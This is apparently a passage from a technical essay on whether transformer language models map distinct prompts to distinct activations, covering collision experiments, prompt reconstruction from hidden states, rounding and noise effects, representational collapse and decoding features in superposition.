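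The proof also assumes that the model adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding, as GPT-2 does. Llama, Mistral and many other recent models instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Without a special start token, such a model has collisions for all parameters. For example, in the prompts "a" and "a a", every position starts with the same embedding and therefore has the same value vector. Attention weights sum to 1, so averaging these identical vectors gives the same vector, whatever the weights are. The residual vectors therefore stay the same at every position through every layer, and both prompts have the same next-token distribution. Many models put a start token before every prompt, which prevents this collision because the start token's value vector differs from the others.

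### Searching for collisions in trained models

Since the theorem does not fully cover real models, the experiments matter. Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, Python code and two large text collections, and compared the last-position vectors of all pairs, about 5 billion. They tested six language models, with GPT-2 and Gemma 3 each in several sizes, and set the threshold for a collision at a distance of 10⁻⁶. They found none. For the other four models, the smallest distances were:

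| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Even the smallest distance is a thousand times the threshold. The paper is inconsistent about the final layer (elsewhere it gives 1.274 for Llama and about 1.14 for Mistral), but this does not affect the conclusion. The closest pairs inspected were almost identical pieces of code, most differing only in trailing newlines.

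They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every vocabulary token to each, which gave more than 343 billion pairs of prompts. For Gemma 3 1B, this is ten times the number of token pairs in the vocabulary, so the comparisons seem to be between prompts that differ only in their last token. Such prompts should be easy to separate, because the last token's embedding directly enters the residual stream at the last position.

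A harder test used 10,000 different Wikipedia passages of 50 tokens, each followed by the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox and a lazy dog. Differences between the passages could reach the last position only through attention. The models always predicted "dog" as the next word, but the smallest distance between any two activations at that position was between 0.012 and 0.087 in the first layer and between 3.5 and 18.9 in the final layer, depending on the model.

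These samples are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, but an independent test had a similar result. Von Strauss compared up to 100,000 texts in Llama 3 and Qwen models. He found no collisions at full precision or when the activations were rounded to 8 bits, and a small number when they were rounded to 4 bits.

According to von Strauss, the distances between prompts grow with depth because the vectors get longer. After he corrected for length, the separation was roughly stable across layers. This qualifies a claim by Nikolaou and colleagues, who take the growing distances as evidence that deeper layers sharpen the distinctions between prompts.

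### Recovering a prompt from its activations

Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SIPIT, that reconstructs a prompt from its activations. The vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so SIPIT can recover the tokens in order. It runs the model on one candidate first token after another until the result matches the stored vector, then keeps that token and searches for the second in the same way, and so on.

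For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of size V, the algorithm needs at most T × V trials. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, that is about a million trials, while the number of possible prompts of that length is about 10⁹⁴. The algorithm uses gradients to try the most likely candidates first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average, compared with 3,889 seconds when it tried candidates in random order. A tenth of the prompts were random sequences of tokens, so the method does not depend on guessing plausible text.

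The algorithm needs the model's weights and the vectors at every position of one layer. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes it as working from the last position's vector alone, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. By their theorem, the last vector determines the prompt, but tokens can't be checked one at a time without the earlier vectors. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies the same problem for the last layer of GPT-2, explains that injectivity guarantees a single correct answer, but that answer is still difficult to compute.

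### From activations to outputs

Two prompts with different final vectors could still have the same next-token distribution. To compute this distribution, the model normalizes r, multiplies it by a matrix U to get a score for each token, and applies softmax to convert the scores into probabilities. Softmax loses some information, since adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

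*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) sketches a proof that such collisions also have probability zero. The distribution is also a real-analytic function of the parameters, so the proof again needs only one θ that separates the two prompts. Hu, Koyejo and Potts start from the θ that makes the final vectors differ, then set the first row of U to the normalized vector for s, the second row to the one for s′, and all other rows to zero. The first token in the vocabulary then has the highest score for s, and the second has the highest for s′. The extension has the same assumptions and limits as the original theorem.

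In exact arithmetic, any difference between two prompts almost surely changes the next-token distribution at least slightly. A claim that a model ignores some difference must therefore mean that the effect is small, since a difference can be recoverable without noticeably affecting what the model does.

Hu and colleagues apply the result to a case where one would expect the effect to be negligible. They told a model in its system prompt to love a certain animal, then had it continue sequences of numbers. When the model predicts these numbers under another system prompt s, its expected loss is a constant plus the average divergence between its distributions under s and under the original prompt. The divergence is zero only if the distributions are the same, so no other prompt fits the data as well as the original.

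In practice, the search for the best prompt could only be approximate. With 10,000 number sequences for each of four animals, it found a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. The theorem guarantees only that the difference in outputs is not exactly zero, but the experiment is evidence that in this case the difference was large enough to detect with enough samples.

### Finitely many prompts and the null space

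Collisions are rare even though features far outnumber dimensions, because prompts produce only finitely many feature configurations. The argument for unavoidable aliasing instead lets f be any list of real numbers. Finitely many configurations have finitely many differences, and for any fixed nonzero difference v, Wv = 0 holds only for a set of matrices W of measure zero. The null space of a typical W therefore contains none of these differences.

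The matrix [1.1, −0.9] from the previous section is a simple example. Each entry in the difference between two on/off patterns is −1, 0 or 1, so the difference is never a nonzero multiple of (0.9, 1.1), the direction of the null space.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, likewise describe the activations that prompts can produce as separate points, with everything between them a "hole". Researchers often steer a model by adding a fixed vector to its activations. Mishra and colleagues prove that, under assumptions like those of the injectivity theorem, the result is almost surely an activation that no prompt could produce. A network with edited activations is therefore usually responding to a state that no text would have caused.

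Some features are functions of the prompt, such as whether it is in French. If the value of such a feature differs between two prompts, the prompts differ, so their activations almost surely differ too. In principle, a decoder could always recover the feature by first recovering the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe (a decoder that researchers train on activations) fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is correct, but only in a weak sense. If a prompt contains the product of two 300-digit primes, the primes are a function of the prompt and so are recoverable from r. But the decoder would still have to factor the product, which might be no easier with the activations than with the text.

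### How close two prompts can come

Exact aliasing of different prompts is therefore rare, and the practical question is how close their activations can be. Consider a start token followed by n copies of the token "a", in an attention layer that weights all positions equally. If the start token has value B and each copy has value A, the average at the last position is

A + (B − A)/(n + 1).

One more copy of "a" changes this by (B − A)/((n + 1)(n + 2)). For n = 1,000, the change is about a millionth of B − A, so the two prompts have very slightly different activations.

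More generally, *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) notes that in a transformer with bounded attention scores, no attention weight at position j can exceed a constant divided by j. Changing one token in a long enough prompt can therefore have only a small direct effect on later positions. However, the constant may be large. If all scores lie between −5 and 5, it is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the bound has no effect until the prompt is longer than 22,000 tokens. In a much shorter prompt, a head can attend almost entirely to a single token.

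### Different situations with the same text

The theorem concerns different sequences of tokens, so it does not apply when different situations give the model the same tokens. A tester may copy a real user's request word for word into an evaluation. A chat program may drop the oldest messages of a long conversation to fit the context window, so that two conversations with different beginnings become the same input. Such situations are common, and they produce identical activations whatever the model's width, precision or training.

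A model can still learn how likely each situation is, given the text. Suppose the same question about a drug's dose comes from a nurse 70% of the time and from a patient 30%, and the text that follows in the training data has distribution p after a nurse's question and q after a patient's. The prediction with the lowest expected loss is 0.7p + 0.3q, and a well-trained model will give approximately this distribution to both. It can respond differently to the nurse and the patient only if the input differs, for example because one of them mentions their job.

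## How noise and rounding make identity a matter of degree

Two different prompts almost never produce identical activations, but their activations can be extremely close. How much a tiny difference can affect later behavior depends on the noise and on how many digits the computer stores. Two configurations are nearly aliased if their activations differ by less than a stated noise or rounding level.

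### Telling two noisy activations apart

Suppose each entry of the activation vector includes independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ:

h = Wf + ξ.

Suppose one of two configurations, f or f′, has occurred, each with probability one half, and a decoder must decide which from h. Let d = ‖W(f − f′)‖ be the distance between the two activation vectors without noise.

The best rule is to choose the configuration that makes the observed h more probable. The density of Gaussian noise decreases with distance from its center, so this means choosing whichever of Wf and Wf′ is closer to h. If f occurred, the decoder makes an error when the noise carries h more than halfway toward Wf′. Only the component of the noise along the line between the two points matters, and this component is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, whatever the width of the layer. The error rate is therefore

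P(error) = Q(d/2σ),

where Q(x) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds x. By symmetry, the rate is the same if f′ occurred.

At a distance of d = 0.1, the error rate is Q(0.5), or about 31%, when σ = 0.1, and Q(5), or about 3 in 10 million, when σ = 0.01. Exact aliases have d = 0, so their error rate is Q(0) = 50% at every σ.

This also limits what the network can do. Suppose the noisy h is the complete state, and let A be any set of outputs. Guessing f when the output is in A and f′ otherwise is one way to decode h, with an error rate of ½ − ½(P(A | f) − P(A | f′)). No decoder has an error rate below Q(d/2σ), so

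|P(A | f) − P(A | f′)| ≤ 1 − 2Q(d/2σ).

At a distance of 0.1, the probability of any behavior can differ between the two configurations by at most 38 percentage points if σ = 0.1, and by at most 4 points if σ = 1. For exact aliases, the maximum difference is zero, which agrees with the earlier proof.

Small differences in many entries add up. If two vectors differ by 0.01 in a single entry and σ = 0.1, the error rate is 48%. If they differ by 0.01 in each of 4,096 entries, the distance is 0.64 and the error rate is about 0.07%. Looking at entries one at a time can therefore make two configurations seem nearly aliased even when the full vectors are easy to tell apart.

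Training can also move activations apart to compensate for noise. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits, with Gaussian noise in the hidden layers. Without noise, the networks made about 50 errors on the validation images, compared with 51 at σ = 0.1, 86 at σ = 0.2 and 2,200 at σ = 0.5. So the distinctions needed for the task survived moderate noise but not strong noise.

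### Counting distinguishable states

Limited resolution also limits how many configurations a layer can keep apart. Suppose every entry of h lies between −R and R, and two values of an entry count as different only if they are at least δ apart. An interval of length 2R has room for at most 1 + 2R/δ such values, so m entries allow at most (1 + 2R/δ)^m combinations. As Shi and colleagues point out, recovering one of N configurations then requires

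log₂ N ≤ m·log₂(1 + 2R/δ).

Suppose each entry in a layer's activations lies between −1 and 1 (R = 1), and values must be at least 0.01 apart to be distinguishable (δ = 0.01). Each entry then has 201 distinguishable values and can hold about 7.65 bits, so a layer of width 4,096 can hold about 31,300 bits. Specifying any on/off pattern of a million features takes a million bits, so the layer cannot distinguish all of these patterns. If exactly 1,000 features are active at once, specifying the pattern takes only about 11,400 bits, which is well within the limit. Without a minimum spacing δ, the width alone gives no finite limit.

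A given encoder may not come close to the bound. For example, W = [1, −1] maps both (0, 0) and (1, 1) to 0, so they are identical at any precision. The bound also assumes that each entry has a sharp resolution δ, but Gaussian noise has no sharp cutoff. Setting δ to ten times σ, for example, would ignore small differences that add up across entries.

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, apply the same kind of count to a whole prompt. They assume that every entry of the prompt's vectors lies between −r and r, and that the model treats all inputs within a small cube of side ε alike. If the model always chooses the most likely token, prompts of T vectors with m entries each can lead to at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(mT) different texts. With r = 1, ε = 0.01 and m = 4,096, that is about 31,300 bits per prompt position. One token from a vocabulary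 of 128,255 takes about 17 bits, so beyond a length of about 1,850T tokens, there are texts that no prompt of T vectors can produce.

The prompt vectors in this argument may take any values, including ones that no token has, so the limit holds for ordinary prompts too. Meyer and colleagues report that their bound was within a factor of ten of the value they measured in trained models. They note that their uniform grid simplifies the number formats computers use, in which the spacing between values depends on their size.

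### Mutual information without noise

Without noise or limited precision, mutual information hardly distinguishes a good encoding from a very poor one, even though it seems like a natural measure of how much a layer preserves.

For example, suppose two independent features are each on half the time, so identifying their on/off pattern takes 2 bits. The matrix W = [1, −1] preserves 1.5 of those bits. Changing it to [1.001, −1] gives (1, 1) an activation of 0.001 instead of 0, so all four patterns have different activations and h contains the full 2 bits. A change of 0.0000001 would do the same. With noise of σ = 0.1, however, the error rate for distinguishing 0 from 0.001 is 49.8%, so both matrices preserve almost exactly 1.5 bits.

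Goldfeld and colleagues explain that in a network without noise whose nonlinear functions are strictly increasing, such as tanh, the mutual information between a continuous input and a hidden layer is infinite. If the input has finitely many possible values, the mutual information equals the entropy of the input for almost all weights. In both cases, the network can store information in arbitrarily small differences between activations. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) notes that even a layer with a single neuron almost always preserves all the information about an input with finitely many possible values. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) extends the result to leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero.

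Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in a well-known 2017 paper that the mutual information between a network's input and its hidden layers fell during training. They estimated it by sorting each neuron's output into bins. Their data had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the true value was 12 bits for almost any weights. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation with smaller bins, the estimates approached 12 bits. They conclude that the original estimates measured how closely the activations of different inputs clustered.

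Adding noise makes it meaningful to measure how much information a neuron preserves about its input. In one of their examples, a neuron computes tanh(wx + b) with noise of σ = 0.01. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class, and the input 3 belongs to another. If the four inputs are equally likely, identifying the input takes 2 bits. With w = 1 and b = 0, the outputs are about −0.995, −0.762, 0.762 and 0.995, and the noisy neuron preserves almost all of the 2 bits. With w = 5 and b = −10, the first three outputs all lie within 0.0001 of −1, so the noisy neuron preserves only about 0.81 bits, just enough to identify the class. Without noise, the neuron would preserve 2 bits in both cases.

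*Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) gives the same geometric explanation, that the information falls when the noise clouds around different inputs overlap more. If a network has no noise of its own, the result depends on the σ the researcher chooses, so a claim that a layer preserves a certain number of bits should also state the noise or precision.

### Rounding

Language models normally run without deliberate noise in their activations, but they do round. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* defines this case precisely.

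The 2026 paper restricts every parameter and intermediate value to a fixed, finite set of numbers, and a deterministic rule rounds the result of each elementary operation to a number in that set. The network's output is still a function of its stored values, so the proof that identical states give identical outputs applies unchanged.

Rounding does change which configurations have identical states. A common format for language models is bf16, which keeps 8 significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can store only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding 1 + 1 first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. So in bf16,

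(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) = 258.

Suppose a layer computes h = 256f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + 258f₄, adding from left to right and rounding to bf16 after each step. In exact arithmetic, (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) are aliased because both give 258. The computer stores 256 for the first and 258 for the second, so later layers can treat them differently. Conversely, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) give 256 and 257 in exact arithmetic, but the computer stores 256 for both. The argument about aliasing therefore applies to the stored values, which h = Wf only approximates. Many chips sum matrix products at higher precision and round only the final result, which makes such errors rarer. They can still occur whenever a model stores a running sum, such as the residual stream, in bf16.

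The later computation must also use the same arithmetic in both runs. If a server adds numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling, the outputs can differ even when the stored values are the same. The order of addition is then another input to the computation, like a random seed.

Rounding can also cause an error without making two states identical. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines an earlier theoretical design in which a transformer looks up a position i using the vector (i, 1, −i, −1), scaled to length 1. In exact arithmetic, the vector for position 7 has a dot product of 1 with itself and a smaller one with every other position's vector, including about 0.9997 with the vector for position 6. The first entries of these two vectors are 0.7 and about 0.6975, and bf16 rounds both to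 0.69921875. After rounding, the dot products are about 0.998 for position 7 and 1.001 for position 6, so the lookup returns the wrong position. The two rounded vectors still differ in their second and fourth entries.

Rounding errors can accumulate over many layers. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares bf16 with fp16, whose relative rounding error is eight times smaller. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 layers, the distance between the activations in the two formats grew from 0.002 at the bottom to 0.92 at the top. Such a difference can change the generated text even if the model always chooses the highest-scoring token, because the two highest scores may be nearly equal.

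A distance of 0.92 is about as large as the smallest final-layer distances that Nikolaou and colleagues found between different prompts in some other models. A bf16 model may still distinguish those prompts. Rounding is deterministic, so a prompt always gets the same errors under the same arithmetic, and two similar prompts may get similar errors that leave the difference between them nearly unchanged. Treating rounding as random noise with the same average size can therefore overestimate how much it obscures differences between prompts.

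### Representational collapse

In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compare a prompt of n tokens with the same prompt after repeating its last token once. They prove that the final-layer vectors at the last position become arbitrarily close as n grows, and call this representational collapse. Rounding should therefore matter once n is large enough.

The two prompts have identical vectors at their first n positions, so we only need to compare position n in the shorter prompt with position n + 1 in the longer one. Both start with the same token embedding. As n grows, the weight of the additional token in the first attention layer shrinks toward zero, as in the earlier example of repeated tokens. The changes in the other weights also shrink if the effect of position fades with distance. The attention outputs therefore approach each other, and the skip connection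 adds the same vector to both, so the inputs to the next layer are also close. The same argument applies to each later layer.

Once the difference is small enough, the computer will usually store the same vector for both prompts, although it may not if a rounding boundary lies between the two values. If the vectors are the same, a model that must state in its next token how many times a word occurs would be wrong for at least one of the prompts. Later tokens could still differ because the key–value caches differ.

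Barbero and colleagues asked Gemma 7B to count the 1s in a sequence, and compared its final-layer vectors for sequences with and without an extra 1. At about 50 digits, the difference between the vectors was near the limit of machine precision. With random digits, the vectors also converged, but more slowly. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart. Lower-precision formats should make the vectors indistinguishable at shorter lengths.

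They also tested Gemini 1.5 on simple questions. When they asked for the last digit of a long row of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" at around 300 digits. It found a zero at the start of the row more easily. Its errors in counting tasks also grew quickly with length, and it often answered 100 for sequences of about 100 items or more.

These failures are weaker evidence for collapse than the measurements in Gemma. A hint that the last digit was not necessarily a one helped considerably, which suggests that rounding was not the only cause. Frequent answers of 100 suggest that the model was guessing a familiar number. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, so the lengths at which they failed may not apply to current systems.

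The assumption that positional effects fade with distance is also doubtful. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that the common method of rotating queries and keys does not always satisfy it. In simulations of one untrained layer, they observed the same convergence with several other ways of encoding position. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues say in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) that no standard application satisfies the assumption.

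They also prove a broader result that does not require the effect of position to fade. For a given transformer and every ε > 0, there is some δ > 0 such that two prompts' next-token distributions differ by at most ε if the prompts have the same length and last token and differ in at most a fraction δ of their tokens. The same δ works for all lengths, so changing a fixed number of tokens has less and less effect as the prompt grows. The proof requires continuous operations and bounded position information.

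Pasten and colleagues gave several models a row of 190 zeros and asked them to continue it. Changing one randomly chosen zero never changed the predicted next digit in 100 trials per model. This is consistent with the theorem, but zero is also a reasonable prediction after a single exception. Changes near the end of the row had the most effect. Barbero and colleagues had argued that early tokens can affect the final vector through more paths, but their bound only sets a maximum for that effect.

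In a more practical test, Pasten and colleagues changed one token in each of 100 Python functions to introduce a syntax error, then asked models whether the code would compile. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave different answers for the correct and incorrect versions in 21% of cases, and phi-4 never did. A model may also miss a syntax error because it has not learned to recognize that kind of error, so these figures do not measure how often the activations were too close to distinguish.

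There are several ways around the theorem. Scaling attention scores with the logarithm of the prompt's length violates its assumptions, and made models more sensitive to changed digits in the experiments. A model can also write intermediate steps before it answers. Barbero and colleagues argue that the limitation persists in this case, but Pasten and colleagues prove their theorem only for a fixed number of steps and leave open what happens when the number grows with the prompt. Limiting how far back attention can reach, as some layers of Gemma 2 do, stops each token's weight from shrinking indefinitely.

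Trained models also seem to limit the mixing of information between positions. In many attention heads, most of the weight goes to the first token, which often has little meaning. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 80% of heads in Llama 3.1 405B showed this pattern strongly. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that it keeps the vectors at different positions from becoming too similar. When they replaced "greatest" with "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the change spread much further to other positions without the start token than with it. Attention to the first token may therefore keep positions within a prompt distinct while reducing the effect of a changed word on other positions.

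### Noise before a threshold

In the cases so far, noise has only made activations harder to distinguish. But noise can also make small differences detectable if it comes before a step that would otherwise discard them.

Suppose a unit outputs 1 if its input exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. Without noise, the inputs 0.8 and 0.9 both give 0, so the output does not distinguish them. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 added to the input, the unit outputs 1 with probability Q(2) ≈ 2% for the input 0.8 and Q(1) ≈ 16% for 0.9.

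A single output is still weak evidence of whether the value is 0.8 or 0.9. Guessing 0.9 when the output is 1 and 0.8 when it is 0 is wrong about 43% of the time. Over 100 trials with independent noise, however, the unit outputs 1 about 2 times on average for 0.8 and 16 times for 0.9, so guessing 0.9 if at least seven outputs are 1, and 0.8 otherwise, is wrong less than 1% of the time. A network could get these repeated readings from many units that receive the same value with separate noise.

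How easily the two inputs can be told apart depends on the amount of noise. At σ = 0.01, the unit almost never outputs 1 for either input. At σ = 1, it outputs 1 with probabilities of about 42% and 46%, so telling the inputs apart takes many more trials than it does with moderate noise. Rounding also applies a set of thresholds, and engineers sometimes add noise before rounding so that differences smaller than a rounding step can still affect the output. This technique is called dithering.

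The values 0.8 and 0.9 already differed without the noise, so a lower threshold of 0.85 would have separated them perfectly.

Adding noise does not make exact aliases distinguishable. If Wf = Wf′ and the noise ξ is independent of which configuration occurred, then Wf + ξ and Wf′ + ξ have the same distribution. Two inputs of 0.8 both make the unit output 1 about 2% of the time, so even a million trials would not help to tell them apart.

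If the noise depends on the features, it can distinguish configurations that have the same average activation. Let W = [1, −1] again, and suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.1 when the second feature is inactive and 0.2 when it is active. The configurations (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have an average activation of 0, but repeated readings vary twice as much for (1, 1), so enough of them would distinguish the two. Rounding errors can also distinguish configurations, because they depend on which numbers the computer adds and not only on the exact sum. In the bf16 example, they separated two configurations that were aliased in exact arithmetic.

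## What nonlinear computation can separate, amplify and merge

No later computation can separate (0, 0) from (1, 1) when W = [1, −1], because both configurations give h = 0. But when two activation vectors differ, the effect of the difference depends on the later computation g. A nonlinear g can recover features that every linear decoder recovers poorly. It can also turn a tiny difference into a large one, or remove a large difference completely.

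### Two features on a line, decoded twice

A linear decoder estimates each feature as a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Let W = [1, −1] again, and suppose f₁ and f₂ are independent and each equal 1 with probability p. Shi and colleagues compare decoders by R², the share of a feature's variance that a decoder recovers:

R² = 1 − (expected squared error) / (variance of the feature).

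The variance of f₁ is p(1 − p), and the decoder ReLU(h) from the first section has an expected squared error of p², so

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

For the best linear decoder, R² is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Since the features are independent, the covariance of f₁ with h = f₁ − f₂ is p(1 − p), and the variance of h is 2p(1 − p). Therefore

R² = [p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2.

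Making the features rarer therefore helps only the ReLU decoder, which recovers about 99% of the variance at p = 0.01.

The best linear estimate of f₁ is h/2 + p. At p = 0.01, the estimate is 0.51 instead of 1 when only the first feature is active, and −0.49 instead of 0 when only the second is. A larger weight on h would improve the first estimate and worsen the second. The ReLU avoids this conflict by replacing negative values with zero.

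The ReLU decoder is better than the linear one when p < 1/3, and the two are equal at p = 1/3. For more common features, the linear decoder is better because both features are often active together. The best possible decoder returns 1 for h = 1, 0 for h = −1, and, for h = 0, the probability that f₁ is active, which is p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). At p = 1/3, this decoder has an R² of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the other two.

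Further computation can recover more. With three directions in a plane, the three readings wᵢ·h for (1, 1, 0) are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so a single ReLU per feature returns (1/2, 1/2, 0). Suppose the features are nonnegative and at most two are active. Subtracting the smallest reading from all three and multiplying by 2/3 then gives (1, 1, 0), and it gives the exact answer for every other such configuration too. This works because

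wᵢ·h = (3/2)fᵢ − (f₁ + f₂ + f₃)/2,

and the smallest feature value is zero. A ReLU network can compute the smallest reading, since min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

### How wide a layer each decoder needs

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) extend the comparison to n features, of which at most s are active. Feature values lie between −1 and 1, and the decoder must recover every feature of every such configuration to within ε. A linear decoder can do this with a width proportional to s² log n. If ε is greater than √5·s^(3/2)/√n, it needs a width of at least the order of (s²/log s)·log(n/s). The required width is therefore nearly quadratic in s.

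If the decoder can be nonlinear, a width proportional to s·log(n/s) is enough for exact recovery, by classical results in compressed sensing. Among all configurations f with Wf = h, the decoder returns the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. In the plane example, the configurations that give h = (1, 0) are (1 + t, t, t), where t is any number. The sum |1 + t| + 2|t| is smallest at t = 0, so the decoder returns (1, 0, 0).

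The growth is quadratic in s because interference from active features can add up. Suppose a linear decoder reads each feature along that feature's own unit-length direction, and no two directions overlap by more than ε/s. Then interference from s active features changes any reading by at most ε. Random directions overlap this little once the width is around s² log n / ε². Choosing other reading directions hardly reduces the width needed. In a much narrower layer, some reading direction overlaps by more than ε/s with the directions of at least 2s other features. At least s of these overlaps have the same sign, so activating those s features together produces an error greater than ε.

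Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for on/off features when the decoder may also add a constant and apply a nondecreasing function such as ReLU. This is consistent with the example of two features on a line, where the ReLU decoder does well only on average. A guarantee for every configuration must also cover those in which the interference is positive and adds up.

A guarantee for one typical configuration requires much less width. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) fixes the set of active features in advance and draws the feature directions at random. A linear decoder then succeeds with high probability at a width proportional to s·log n.

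A layer can keep many configurations distinct without making their features easy to read. For example, take a million features, a width of 4,096 and an allowed error of 1/2. The argument by Garg and colleagues shows that random directions have about a 99% chance of working for every set of up to 4 active features. Vompa's formula allows 26 active features with the same chance of success and no noise, but only for one set chosen in advance. Both formulas are sufficient conditions, so the true limits may be higher, but 4 and 26 are far below 2,048, the number of active features for which a layer of this width can give every configuration its own activation vector in exact arithmetic.

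A single later layer works much like a linear decoder followed by a nonlinear function. Several layers together can do more, and Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement an iterative decoder, which estimates the active features, compares the result with the activation vector and corrects the estimate. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

### Amplifying small differences

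The matrix W = [1.001, −1] from the previous section gives h = 0 for (0, 0) and h = 0.001 for (1, 1). Let the later computation be

g(h) = ReLU(1000h) − ReLU(1000h − 1).

This function is 0 for negative h, rises with a slope of 1,000 between 0 and 0.001, and stays at 1 after that. The two configurations are nearly aliased, but their outputs are 0 and 1.

The Lipschitz constant of g is the smallest number L for which

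‖g(h) − g(h′)‖ ≤ L‖h − h′‖

holds for all h and h′. Here L = 1,000. More generally, if two activation vectors are a distance d apart and a task requires outputs a distance C apart, then L must be at least C/d.

No single layer has to be this steep. The Lipschitz constant of a stack of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. Thirty layers that each stretch distances by a factor of at most 1.5 could together stretch them by a factor of up to about 190,000. A network reaches this limit only if every layer stretches the same difference as much as it can. Some later steps, such as choosing the highest-scoring token, have no finite Lipschitz constant.

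Amplification does not remove noise already in the activations. If h includes noise with σ = 0.1, multiplying it by 1,000 turns the difference of 0.001 into 1 and raises σ to 100, so the two configurations are as hard to tell apart as before. But amplification protects a difference from later noise or rounding. A later layer that rounds to the nearest 0.01 stores both 0 and 0.001 as 0, but it preserves the difference if it has first grown to 1.

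### Merging distinct activations

ReLU maps −1 and −2 to the same value, 0. If no other path carries the difference between the two inputs, the proof about identical states applies to all later computation.

Current language models mostly use smooth activation functions, which shrink differences without quite removing them. GELU maps −3 to about −0.004 and −4 to about −0.0001, so a difference of 1 shrinks to about 0.004. A transformer layer can reduce a difference in the residual stream only if its output cancels part of that difference.

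Merging is useful because most computations should ignore some differences between inputs. For on/off values x₁ and x₂, the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. Suppose the inputs are readings from a layer in superposition, and interference changes 0 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.8. The unit still outputs the correct value, ReLU(−0.1) = 0. But if both features are on and interference changes the readings to 1.1 and 1.05, the unit outputs 1.15 instead of 1, so the error passes through.

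Two ReLUs can correct errors on both sides. The function

c(x) = ReLU(2x − 1/2) − ReLU(2x − 3/2)

is 0 for every x up to 1/4 and 1 for every x from 3/4, so it maps 0.1 to 0 and 1.1 to 1. Between these values its slope is 2, and it moves 0.4 and 0.6 apart to 0.3 and 0.7. The same function therefore merges activations near the expected values and amplifies differences between them.

### Removing interference from layer to layer

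Correcting each feature this way takes two neurons per feature, but a layer in superposition has more features than neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs layers in which features share neurons. One such layer computes, for every pair of features at once, whether both are active. Each neuron sums a small random subset of the features, subtracts 1, and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 0 if fewer than two features in its subset are active. The answer for a given pair is the average output of all neurons connected to both features. If both are active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. Otherwise, nearly all of them output 0, because a sparse input seldom activates two features in the same subset.

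Each such layer leaves some error, which could grow exponentially over many layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate these layers with correction layers. A correction layer takes up to roughly m^1.5 on/off features in m dimensions and returns the same features with the interference divided by a large factor, provided the interference was small enough to begin with. The combined network can carry out L steps of logic on n features in 2L layers. Its width is about n^(2/3)·s², ignoring logarithmic factors, where s is the maximum number of features active at any step. It works for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that stay within this limit.

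This proves that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. The result is also asymptotic. For a million features, n^(2/3) is 10,000, which exceeds the width of many language models even before including the factor s² and the logarithms. Hänni and colleagues add that real features may take more than two values, and that many may not be sparse.

Their theory makes a testable prediction. If a trained network corrects small errors between layers, small changes to its activations should have little effect on its output, and larger changes should have a disproportionately large effect.

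### Moving activations until the output changes

An activation plateau is a range of changes to an activation vector that barely affects later layers. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) reported plateaus in GPT-2 in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*. In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) describe how moving from one input's activations to another's can have little effect for most of the way and then cause a rapid change.

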